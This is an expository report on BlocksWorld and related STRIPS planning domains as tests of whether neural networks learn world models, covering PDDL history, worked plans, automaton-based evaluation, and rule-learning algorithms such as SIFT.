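# BlocksWorld and Other Symbolic Planning Benchmarks as Tests of Learned World Models

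## What BlocksWorld and the STRIPS planning domains are

BlocksWorld is a toy problem in artificial intelligence. Some blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a gripper that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange them into a required pattern. The gripper has four actions, and a few lines of text define when each one is possible and what it changes. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal, use several dozen such problems and call each one a domain, meaning a shared set of rules. An instance of a domain adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal.

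Slaney and Thiébaux acknowledge in *Blocks World* that the domain has little practical use, but note that it has been by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have used it to test whether neural networks acquire world models, which are learned models that predict which actions are possible and what state follows from each. They train a network on records of actions taken in BlocksWorld, without showing it the rules, and then test whether it has acquired such a model. For most of what networks learn, nobody can settle this question outright because the true rules are unknown, but the rules of BlocksWorld are known and fit in a small table. It is harder to determine how much a good score in such a small world shows about a network's ability to generalise.

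### From SHRDLU to the planning competition

The blocks in BlocksWorld predate its planning rules. Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a simulated collection of blocks and pyramids and moved them on request. The project was about language, and the blocks gave the conversation a subject.

The form of the rules came from a planning program for Shakey, a robot that a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was building in the same years. Shakey rolled between rooms and pushed boxes around. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described the program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, while the code was still unfinished. Later work cites the conference paper by Fikes and Nilsson (1971), also titled *STRIPS*.

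Their main difficulty was the frame problem. An earlier SRI system, by Cordell Green, expressed the results of actions as logical axioms and needed further axioms for everything an action left unchanged. If the robot moved from one place to another, the system had to prove that each box was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes instead described an action by its preconditions and two lists of statements, one to add to the description of the world and one to delete from it. Anything on neither list was assumed to stay the same. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson called this the "STRIPS assumption" and thought the representation was arguably the work's key technical contribution. They also acknowledged that the framework made severe simplifications: only one action could happen at a time, nothing changed unless a planned action changed it, and actions took no time.

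The 1970 note uses "world model" to mean the description of a single state, so a planner searches through many world models. In current research on neural networks, and in this report, the phrase refers to the rules that lead from one state to the next. "STRIPS" originally named the program but now usually means the notation.

Comparing planners required a common file format, so Drew McDermott and colleagues wrote the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) in 1998 for a contest at that year's conference on AI planning systems. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) said in the manual, *PDDL*, that they hoped to encourage empirical evaluation and standard problem sets in comparable notations. Five planners took part, and McDermott (2000) reported in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* that all of them solved problems in the STRIPS framework, with slight extensions. ICAPS's *The 1st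 International Planning Competition, 1998* lists many plans of 30 or 40 steps and some of more than 100, though 52 of the 140 STRIPS problems in the opening round went unsolved. The contest became the International Planning Competition, and BlocksWorld joined it in 2000.

### States, actions and plans

A STRIPS problem is a tuple P = (F, A, I, G). F is a set of atoms, which are single facts, such as "block A is on block B", that are true or false in any given state. A is the set of actions, I is the set of atoms true at the start, and G is the set of atoms that must be true at the end. A state s is the set of atoms that are currently true, and all other atoms are false.

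Each action a has three sets of atoms attached to it: its preconditions pre(a), its add effects add(a) and its delete effects del(a). The action is applicable in s when pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, when all its preconditions hold. Carrying it out gives the successor state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

so the deletes come out and then the adds go in. A plan is a sequence of actions in which the first is applicable in I, each later one is applicable in the state left by its predecessor, and the last state contains every atom in G. Atoms that G does not mention may end up either way.

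The order of the two operations matters only when one action adds and deletes the same atom, which no applicable BlocksWorld action does. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, apply the deletes first, while Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, apply the adds first, as (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a). In a common encoding of Gripper, a domain about a robot that carries balls between rooms, the robot can "move" from a room to that same room. It stays there if the deletes come first, but ends up in no room if the adds come first.

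PDDL splits a problem into two files. The domain file holds the rules in lifted form, with variables, so stack(x, y) stands for putting any block x on any block y. The problem file names the objects, the initial atoms and the goal. Replacing the variables with particular objects gives the grounded atoms and actions that the tuple above refers to. With n blocks, and excluding cases where a block is on itself, BlocksWorld has (n+1)² grounded atoms and 2n² grounded actions. That makes 16 atoms and 18 actions for three blocks, and 81 atoms and 128 actions for eight. There are four lifted rules regardless of the number of blocks. A network that receives the 128 actions as unrelated symbols therefore faces a different learning problem from one that also receives the block names in each action.

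### The four BlocksWorld actions

Five kinds of atom describe a state. on(x, y) means that block x sits directly on block y, and ontable(x) means that x sits on the table. clear(x) means that x is free to be lifted or built upon. holding(x) means that the gripper is holding x, and handempty means that it is holding nothing. *4 Op-blocks world*, the domain file from the 2000 competition, defines the actions as follows.

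| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x): lift x off the table | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| put-down(x): set x on the table | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y): set x on y | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y): lift x off y | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

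That makes 9 preconditions, 9 add effects and 9 delete effects. These 27 entries fully specify when each action in the domain is allowed and what it changes, and they have been stable. All 27 are the same in *4 Op-blocks world* and in the prompt that researchers gave to language models in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

The BlocksWorld actions in the table are more regular than those of an arbitrary domain would be. Each action deletes exactly its own preconditions. Pick-up and put-down undo each other, as do stack and unstack, so every action can be reversed. The Gripper domain breaks the first pattern, because the robot must be in a room to pick up a ball there and is still in the room afterwards. A learning method that assumed every action deletes all its preconditions would get BlocksWorld right and Gripper wrong, which is one reason to test on more than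 one domain.

Lifting a block off the table deletes clear(x), although a block in the air has nothing on top of it. This delete keeps the gripper from stacking a block on itself. Without it, holding(A) and clear(A) can be true together, and those are the preconditions of stack(A, A). A set of lecture notes hosted at Cardiff University, also called *Blocks World*, has this problem because it uses "clear" in the ordinary sense and omits the delete. The atom's meaning is set by the 27 entries, not by the English word.

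### A three-block problem, step by step

The Cardiff notes work through the Sussman anomaly, a problem named after Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the 1970s. Block C starts on block A, and block B starts alone on the table. The goal has two atoms, on(A, B) and on(B, C), so the finished tower has A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. A plan with six actions is enough to reach this goal.

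| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| unstack(C, A) | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| put-down(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| pick-up(B) | ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C), holding(B) |
| stack(B, C) | ontable(A), ontable(C), on(B, C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
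| pick-up(A) | ontable(C), on(B, C), clear(B), holding(A) |
| stack(A, B) | ontable(C), on(B, C), on(A, B), clear(A), handempty |

At the start, only two of the 18 grounded actions are applicable. The gripper can lift C off A or B off the table. It cannot lift A, because clear(A) is missing from the state, and it cannot pick C up from the table, because ontable(C) is missing. Unstacking C removes on(C, A), clear(C) and handempty, then adds holding(C) and clear(A). The facts about B and the table do not change, by the STRIPS assumption.

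The problem got its name because the obvious strategy of reaching one goal atom and then the other does badly on it. Suppose a planner starts with on(A, B). It moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to move B onto C. The resulting plan has ten steps, four of which cancel out. Starting with on(B, C) is no better, because C is still on A, and putting B on C would leave A under two blocks. A planner has to interleave the two goals. So even with three blocks, a planner can know the rules and still not find a good plan.

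### The sister domains

Studies of learned world models rarely rely on blocks alone. Five other domains turn up repeatedly.

In Logistics, packages have to reach their destinations. Trucks drive within a city and airplanes fly between cities, so a package bound for another city usually needs a truck, then a plane, then another truck. The domain dates from the 1998 competition.

In the Ferry domain, a single boat carries cars between locations, at most one at a time. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes its actions as sailing, boarding and disembarking, and says each car has a target location.

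Gripper, the ball-carrying domain already mentioned, also dates from 1998. The robot has two grippers, so it can carry two balls on each trip. A plan that carries one at a time still works but takes more steps than necessary.

The sliding-tile puzzle has numbered tiles in a frame with one empty space, and any tile next to the space can slide into it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues use versions with five and eight tiles. Each move changes which moves are possible next, so a model that loses track of the empty space makes errors immediately.

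Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle on a grid, in which an agent must push boxes onto marked cells and cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner can therefore never be moved out, whereas in BlocksWorld every mistake can be reversed.

As *AIPS Competitions* describes it, McDermott also included a domain in the 1998 contest that was a Logistics problem disguised with "semantically useless names" for its objects and operators. The names make no difference to a classical planner because it works from the preconditions and effects.

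### Why these domains suit the test of a learned model

The most obvious advantage of BlocksWorld as a test is that its true rules are known. Researchers call these rules the reference model, and they can compare learned rules with it entry by entry to see which of the 9 preconditions and 18 effects the learner found or missed, and whether it added any that don't exist. Recovery of the rules has to be defined carefully, because a learner may represent the state with different atoms and still predict the result of every action correctly.

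Software can generate planning data with very little effort, so researchers don't have to collect examples in the world. The 2024 paper *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* builds its datasets in three steps: make up an initial state and a goal, write them as a PDDL problem, and solve it with Fast Downward, a standard classical planner. This produced 28,000 distinct BlocksWorld samples. Other studies run a simulator without goals and record a trace, which is a sequence of actions with or without the states between them. For most of their domains, Núñez-Molina and colleagues generated 100,000 training traces of up to 50 domain actions and 200,000 test traces of up to 200. The simulator also recorded whether each action was applicable at the point where it occurred, which is the label a learner needs most.

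Building states at random does not by itself make all arrangements of blocks equally likely, so Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program, BWSTATES, that draws states uniformly to make experiments sound. The abstract of *Blocks World Revisited* attributes the poor reputation of toy domains largely to superficial understanding, which led to poor experimental method. Restricting the instances can be just as useful. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026) considers only problems in which all n blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. The shortest plan then always has 2(n−1) steps, and no block can be ignored, so the quality of a plan is easy to judge.

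A program can check a plan mechanically. Howey and colleagues built the plan validator VAL for the third planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Given the domain, the instance and a plan, VAL applies the actions one at a time, testing the preconditions before each, and tests the goal at the end. They point out that even a planner proved sound is sound only relative to its developers' interpretation of the rules, so a shared checker was useful.

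Checking each step matters because a plan with an illegal action can still appear to reach its goal. In the three-block problem, the sequence pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B) fails at the third action, because A is then at the bottom of a stack of three and cannot be lifted. Applying the listed effects anyway would produce a state containing both on(A, B) and on(B, C), which satisfies the goal. That state would also contain on(C, A), so the blocks would form a ring, each resting on the next. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* that a run may reach its goal after an illegal intermediate action, and that scoring only the outcome hides this.

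Once a learned model takes the form of STRIPS rules, an ordinary planner can run on it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues extract preconditions and effects from their trained networks, give them to an existing planner, and check whether the plans it finds also work under the true rules. If a modern planner returns a bad plan for a small instance, the cause is probably the learned rules rather than the planner, because planners have become much stronger. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 past competition entrants on modern computers. On one common set of instances, the strongest 1998 planner in the collection solved 42, while the strongest from 2023 solved 953.

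The ring of blocks shows that a single error in the learned rules can produce a false plan, meaning one that works under the learned model but fails under the true rules. Suppose a network has learned 26 of the 27 entries correctly and has missed only that pick-up requires clear(x). The four-step sequence is then a valid plan under the learned rules, and a planner looking for the shortest solution will choose it over the correct six-step plan.

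## What action sequences can reveal about the rules

Networks that learn BlocksWorld often see only sequences of actions, so how much they can learn depends on how far those sequences determine the rules. For example, a network can have an error that shows only in sequences where the gripper tries to lift a covered block off the table.

### Exact prediction of the next action

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, frame the question in terms of a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time and moves to a definite next state after each. BlocksWorld with a fixed set of blocks and a fixed start fits this definition. The symbols are the grounded actions, and an inapplicable action leads to a reject state that the machine cannot leave. Excluding the reject state, three blocks give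 22 states, 13 with the gripper empty and 9 with it holding a block, and seven blocks give 65,990.

A sequence model assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the actions so far. Vafa and colleagues say that the model recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence, the continuations it can generate with positive probability are exactly those that are legal from the resulting state. Exact next-token prediction requires that, after every legal sequence, the model gives positive probability to exactly the single actions that are legal next. This sounds weaker because it concerns only one step.

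Recovery and exact next-token prediction are provably equivalent. A single action is a continuation of length one, so recovery implies exact next-token prediction. Conversely, a long continuation is legal only if each of its actions is legal at the point where it occurs, because no action leads out of the reject state. A model that correctly judges the legality of every single action therefore also correctly judges whole continuations.

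The equivalence holds only for exact prediction. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A model that chooses each column with probability 1/7, regardless of earlier moves, contains no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states.

Random guessing would do badly in BlocksWorld, where only two of the 18 actions are legal at the start of the three-block problem above. But the legal next actions reveal little about the lower blocks in a stack. With three blocks, no two states share the same set of legal actions. With four, the towers A on B on C on D and A on B on D on C both allow only unstack(A, B), so a test of the next action alone cannot show whether a model distinguishes these two towers.

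### Telling states apart

A longer test can tell the two towers apart. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. For the two towers, one such continuation is unstack(A, B), put-down(A), unstack(B, C), which is legal from the tower where B sits on C and fails at its third action on the other. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this theorem.

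In the compression test, two different sequences reach the same state, and the model has to allow the same continuations after both. From the three-block start, unstack(C, A), put-down(C) leaves all the blocks on the table. So does the longer sequence unstack(C, A), stack(C, B), unstack(C, B), put-down(C). A model that allows pick-up(A) after the short sequence but not the long one scores zero for that pair, even if it treats every other continuation the same.

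The distinction test uses two action sequences that reach different states. A continuation separates them if it is allowed after the first and forbidden after the second. Recall is the share of continuations that separate the sequences under the true rules and also do so according to the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that really do separate the states. The blind guesser in the disc game has a recall of zero. Trained networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers counted an action as allowed if its probability was above 0.01. They also sampled continuations instead of listing them all.

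The main example in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, trained on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. The paper also tests two existing networks that predict moves in the board game Othello, but it does not test BlocksWorld.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
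|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, randomly generated games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three Manhattan networks proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, an excellent result by the usual measure. The random-walk network scored 100% on compression when the test compared single next turns, but 50% with longer continuations. The failures had practical consequences. Replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones reduced the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, while the random-walk network stayed at 99%.

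In both settings, networks trained on random behaviour recovered more of the rules than networks trained on purposeful behaviour. This matters for BlocksWorld because some datasets contain a planner's solutions and others contain random actions. A planner that always finds the shortest solution never stacks a block and immediately lifts it off again, so its plans contain few examples of different routes to the same state.

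The same paper tests language models of the time on a seating puzzle. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the score is of historical interest, but the result shows that a model can answer correctly without a consistent picture of the state.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a trained network learns a new task. They gave every state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small number of labelled sequences, and repeated this with many random labellings. A network that generalises by state should give the same label to sequences that reach the same state, and often different labels to sequences that reach different states.

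Most models did not reliably treat equal states alike and tell different states apart. On Othello, where 1 is a perfect score, a transformer already trained to predict legal moves scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the earlier training had not helped. In another experiment, a transformer predicted simulated planetary orbits almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force, its answers implied a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

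The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping together states with the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct Othello boards, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. A BlocksWorld network that did this would treat the two four-block towers as the same state when learning a new task. It could still satisfy the condition for recovery, because a transformer rereads the whole history at each step and can work out each legal move without ever computing the full arrangement of blocks. The 2024 definition of recovery concerns the model's behaviour and leaves open how the network represents the world.

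### Why legal sequences are star-free

The results so far hold for any finite automaton. STRIPS problems yield a restricted kind of automaton, and this restriction is why transformers are plausible learners for them.

The plans that solve a STRIPS problem form a formal language, which is a set of sequences. This language is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise it. Star-free languages are a smaller class of regular languages, built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without the "star" operation that repeats a pattern any number of times. The set of sequences of the form abab...ab is star-free because it consists of exactly the sequences of a's and b's that never start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The set of sequences with an even number of a's and nothing else is regular but not star-free, because recognising it requires counting in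 twos.

Lin and Bercher (2022), in *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL*, compare the solutions of planning problems with star-free languages. The plans of any STRIPS problem form a star-free language. The main reason appears in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016), which points out that repeating a STRIPS action right after executing it changes nothing. The second time, the action deletes only atoms that are already gone or that it immediately restores, and adds only atoms that are already there. So no STRIPS problem can have as its plans exactly the sequences in which an action a occurs a multiple of three times.

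The argument also applies to sequences of actions. Action a followed by action b deletes del(a) ∪ del(b) and then adds (add(a) \ del(b)) ∪ add(b), so the pair behaves like one larger STRIPS action. The same is true of a sequence of any length. When repeated, a sequence either becomes inapplicable or leaves the state as it was after the first round. It can never alternate between two states, as counting in twos would require. The star-free languages are exactly the regular languages whose automata never count in this way. In BlocksWorld, the sequence unstack(C, A), stack(C, B) works once and then fails, because C is no longer on A.

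Not every star-free language is the set of plans that solve some STRIPS problem. A language that contains only the sequence aaa is star-free, but if aaa solves a STRIPS problem, then a single a solves it too. With conditional effects, which let one action do different things in different states, the set of valid plans may not be star-free. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the puzzle Lights Out as an example. Pressing a switch turns a lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, so the result depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even.

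The link to transformers comes from Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. A transformer's attention mechanism usually draws on a weighted mixture of earlier positions in a sequence, but hard attention puts all the weight on a single position. Yang and colleagues proved that transformers with hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages when each position can look only at earlier ones and has no other information about its place in the sequence. Their proof uses a temporal logic with an operator "since", which can express that no action has deleted an atom since some action added it.

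That operator is enough to check a precondition. Suppose that in the three-block problem the gripper has carried out unstack(C, A), put-down(C), pick-up(B), stack(B, C), and a network has to judge whether pick-up(C), which requires clear(C), is legal now. The first action deleted clear(C), the second added it, and the fourth deleted it again. Only the latest change counts, so pick-up(C) is illegal. A hard-attention head finds the latest relevant action directly, and Núñez-Molina and colleagues built a network with one such head per atom for experiments described in a later section.

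These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The transformers in common use also have soft attention, which spreads over many positions. Sarrof and colleagues asked when ordinary transformers trained on short plans can verify longer ones with the same objects. They construct a STRIPS problem with three actions: b switches an atom on, a switches it off, and e leaves it alone. Any action may occur at any time, so b may switch on what is already on. A network then has to find the last action other than e, and their theory predicts that ordinary transformers will not learn to do this for plans longer than those in training.

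The task is much easier if every effect changes the state, because the adds and deletes of each atom then alternate. An atom's current value is therefore its starting value plus the number of adds minus the number of deletes. For clear(C) in the sequence above, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, or false. Soft attention can compute these counts. Sarrof and colleagues call such domains well-formed and proved, within a formal model of training, that transformers learn to verify plans of any length in them.

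BlocksWorld is well-formed partly because pick-up and unstack delete clear(x). If they didn't, put-down(x) would add clear(x) when it was already true, and the count for clear(x) would rise each time a block was picked up and put down.

### Rules that differ on paper

Suppose pick-up(x) had an additional precondition that the gripper is not holding x, which PDDL can express as a negated precondition. The new version would permit the same action sequences and produce the same results as the original. Pick-up already requires handempty, and in every state reachable from a legal start, handempty is true only when the gripper holds no block.

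A claim that a learned model matches the true rules can therefore mean several things. Textual identity requires the same predicates, under the same names, in the same entries. Action sequences don't contain the word "ontable", so a network trained only on them can't reasonably be expected to meet this standard. Structural identity requires the two sets of rules to be the same after consistent renaming of predicates, such as changing clear(x) to free(x) throughout. Behavioural equivalence requires only that the same actions be legal after the same sequences from corresponding starts. The version with the added precondition is behaviourally equivalent to the original but not structurally identical, because pick-up now has four preconditions instead of three and renaming cannot remove one.

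Action sequences can show at most that a set of rules is behaviourally equivalent to the true one. Equivalent sets of rules generate the same sequences, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Any reason to choose the shorter set has to come from elsewhere, such as a general preference for simple rules.

Equivalence also depends on which starting states count. If a start could mark the gripper as empty while it was holding A, the added precondition would make a difference. Núñez-Molina and colleagues do not rule out such starts, because their definition of a valid trace ignores the starting state. It requires only that, for each precondition of each action, the last action that affected the atom made it true, or no earlier action affected it. Under this definition, pick-up(A), stack(A, B), unstack(C, B) is valid, although A and C would have to be on B at once. STRIPS treats on(C, B) and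 clear(B) as separate atoms, and only the legal starting states keep them consistent.

### LOCM and SIFT

The automaton results apply to grounded actions in one instance at a time. Rules that hold for any number of blocks have to be lifted, and a learner can find them only if the actions in its data include the names of their objects. Two systems learn lifted rules from such data without any information about states.

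Cresswell, McCluskey and West described the earlier one, LOCM, in 2013. It looks at pairs of actions on the same object, with no other action on that object between them, to find which actions switch a property of the object on and which switch it off. LOCM handles large amounts of data but relies on heuristics, and *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) gives a small domain on which it fails. One action in that domain needs two conditions, p₁ and p₂, and uses up both, while two other actions each supply one. Either condition explains why the action never occurs twice in a row, and LOCM finds only one of them.

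Their own algorithm, SIFT, starts from the same idea but tests every possible predicate separately. It treats each predicate as a hypothesis about which actions affect it and through which of their arguments. For ontable(x), the hypothesis is that only pick-up(x) and put-down(x) affect it.

BlocksWorld has 93 hypotheses of this kind. A predicate without arguments could depend on any non-empty set of the four actions, giving 15 possibilities. The actions have six argument positions in total, because stack and unstack each involve two blocks, and a predicate of one block could depend on any non-empty set of these positions, giving 63. A predicate of two blocks could depend on any non-empty set of four options, stack or unstack with the blocks in either order, giving another 15.

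SIFT then checks each hypothesis against the traces. It assumes that effects always change the state, so an atom that has just become true can only become false next. Two successive actions that affect the same atom must therefore have opposite signs. For example, SIFT discards the hypothesis that only pick-up(x) affects some predicate p(x) if a trace contains pick-up(A), put-down(A), pick-up(A), because pick-up would need the opposite sign to itself. The hypothesis for ontable(x) passes if pick-up and put-down have opposite signs. Checking the signs amounts to colouring a graph with two colours, which takes time proportional to the graph's size.

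The surviving hypotheses become the predicates of the learned domain, and their signs give each action's effects. SIFT cannot, however, tell a predicate from its negation. To find an action's preconditions, SIFT collects every atom over the action's arguments that had the same value each time the action occurred.

In BlocksWorld, SIFT keeps nine predicates, where the standard rules have five. The four extra ones are "on" with its arguments swapped, an undirected "on" that is true of two touching blocks whichever is on top, "x is on some block", and "nothing is on x". The last is the everyday meaning of "clear", which SIFT finds alongside the official one. SIFT also adds the superfluous precondition discussed above, because the gripper is never holding x just before pick-up(x). Its rules for BlocksWorld are written differently from the standard ones but produce correct behaviour.

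Gösgens and colleagues prove that every predicate of the hidden domain passes the test on any set of traces. If the traces start from the same state and together involve every atom of the instance, the learned rules also permit every trace in the data, and they forbid any action that appears in the data wherever the true rules forbid it. The guarantee for other instances is weaker. Some finite set of traces is always enough to produce a domain equivalent to the hidden one, but the proof is for extended traces, which also record when two action sequences reach the same state. They add that it may be impossible in general to decide whether a particular set is enough.

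For that reason, the researchers also tested SIFT experimentally. It learned BlocksWorld rules from five random traces of about 85 actions each, taken from an instance with seven blocks, and those rules passed every check on traces with eight blocks. The researchers had chosen the trace length to make all the checks succeed, so the result measures how little data SIFT needs and is not an independent test of its accuracy.

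Even a correct algorithm can fail to learn the rules of some domains from action sequences. In Grid, a robot opens locked cells with keys and cannot lock them again. Each trace therefore shows a lock opening at most once, from one neighbouring cell, and gives no evidence that opening it from another side would have led to the same state. SIFT failed every check on Grid when given only plain traces, but passed them all when also told which sequences ended in the same state. It mostly failed on Sokoban too, but for a more practical reason. Random play soon pushes the boxes into positions from which little else can happen. Adding a pull action to the game removed the problem.

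The assumption that effects always change the state is mild for BlocksWorld, but it excludes some ordinary encodings, such as the Gripper rules that let the robot "move" from a room to the same room.

### Traces that leave things out

SIFT's other requirement is harder to meet outside a simulator. A STRIPS action must include as arguments all the objects whose atoms it changes, so a trace must contain unstack(C, A) even though "lift C" would fully identify the move. Recording actions in this form requires already knowing a good deal about the rules.

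Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, use a notation they call STRIPS+, which lets an action leave an object unnamed if its preconditions pick out exactly one candidate. The block under x is the only z for which on(x, z) is true, so unstack(x) is enough. Naming only the lower block would also be enough, because at most one block can sit directly on it. An unstack action with no arguments would not be enough, because several blocks may be free to lift.

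Their algorithm, SYNTH, has to find such descriptions. For each action, it combines atoms until the combination fits exactly one object in every recorded state where the action occurs. It can then use that object to describe others. Once SYNTH has found all the unnamed objects, the remaining problem is the familiar one of learning from complete actions and states. Jansen and colleagues prove the method correct and complete for rules whose hidden objects can be identified one at a time in this way. Unlike SIFT, SYNTH needs the states as input.

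In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) combine the two approaches and work out which information can be missing from the actions and which from the states. In their Delivery domain, an agent carries objects between the cells of a grid. The algorithm SIFT+ can learn the rules without seeing any state when the actions are "move to a cell", "pick up an object" and "drop", which don't specify where the agent was or what it is carrying. It first infers a predicate that is true of exactly one cell at a time, the agent's position, and uses it to fill in the missing arguments of the other actions.

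If the move actions name only a direction, such as "up" or "right", the traces must also show the agent's position and which cells are neighbours. If "pick up" does not name its object either, the traces must also show what is in the agent's cell, and no cell may contain more than one object. A second algorithm, SYNTH+, covers both cases. It can learn the sliding-tile puzzle from four actions without arguments if the traces always show where the empty space is and give some local information about the tiles' positions.

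## How hard BlocksWorld is and what its rules leave out

SIFT, the rule-learning algorithm from the previous section, learned the BlocksWorld rules from about 425 recorded actions, partly because the domain is simple. In *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains*, Helmert (2001) asked whether planning systems that all do well in a domain succeed because they are strong or because the task is simple. The same question arises when a neural network learns the domain.

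### Atoms, actions and states

With n blocks, there are n atoms each of the forms ontable(x), clear(x), and holding(x), one handempty atom, and n(n − 1) atoms of the form on(x, y) with two different blocks, for a total of n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The gripper can pick up or put down any of the n blocks and stack or unstack any of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which makes 2n + 2n(n − 1) = 2n² actions. Some programs also count on(x, x), a block sitting on itself, which is why *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) reports 19 atoms for three blocks instead of 16, alongside the expected 18 actions.

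Almost all combinations of atoms in BlocksWorld are impossible, for example because they put one block in two places. Counting every combination as a state would give eight blocks 2⁸¹ states, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a set of test questions about actions and their results, gives a bound of this kind, 2 to the power N² + 2N for N objects.

To count the real states, start with an empty gripper. Write the n blocks in a row, in any of n! orders, and cut the row into k stacks by choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. The position of a stack on the table doesn't matter, so each arrangement turns up k! times. The number of arrangements is therefore

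H(n) = Σₖ (n!/k!) · C(n − 1, k − 1), for k from 1 to n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For three blocks this gives 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. If the gripper is holding a block, there are n choices for that block and H(n − 1) arrangements of the others, counting H(0) as 1. The total is H(n) + n · H(n − 1).

| Blocks | Atoms | Grounded actions | States with empty gripper | All states |
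|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 18 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | 25 | 32 | 73 | 125 |
| 5 | 36 | 50 | 501 | 866 |
| 8 | 81 | 128 | 394,353 | 695,417 |

Few actions are legal in any one state. An empty gripper can lift only the top block of each stack, so there are as many legal actions as stacks. A gripper holding a block can place it on any stack or on the table, so there is one more legal action than there are stacks. Over all states with eight blocks, an average of 3.0 of the 128 actions are legal, so a model that labeled every action illegal would be right for nearly 98% of state-action pairs. *Exploring the Blocks World state space* gives algorithms for computing such averages exactly.

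### How little there is to learn

The lifted rules stay the same size as the number of blocks grows. A learner that already knows the five kinds of atom and the names and arguments of the four actions only has to fill in the rules. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2018) lists 11 atoms that could appear in the rule for an action on two blocks: handempty, two each for holding, clear and ontable, and four for on, including the odd cases on(x, x) and on(y, y). An action on one block has five. Pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack together have 5 + 5 + 11 + 11 = 32 candidate atoms.

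Each of the 32 candidate atoms may or may not be a precondition of its action, and the action may add it, delete it or leave it alone. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 options per atom and 6³² possible rule sets, about 8 × 10²⁴. Specifying one of them takes 32 × log₂ 6 ≈ 83 bits, about as much information as 12 typed characters. Aineto and colleagues also assume that an action deletes only its own preconditions and never adds an atom that is already a precondition. This leaves four options per atom and reduces the total to 64 bits. The true BlocksWorld rules satisfy the assumption.

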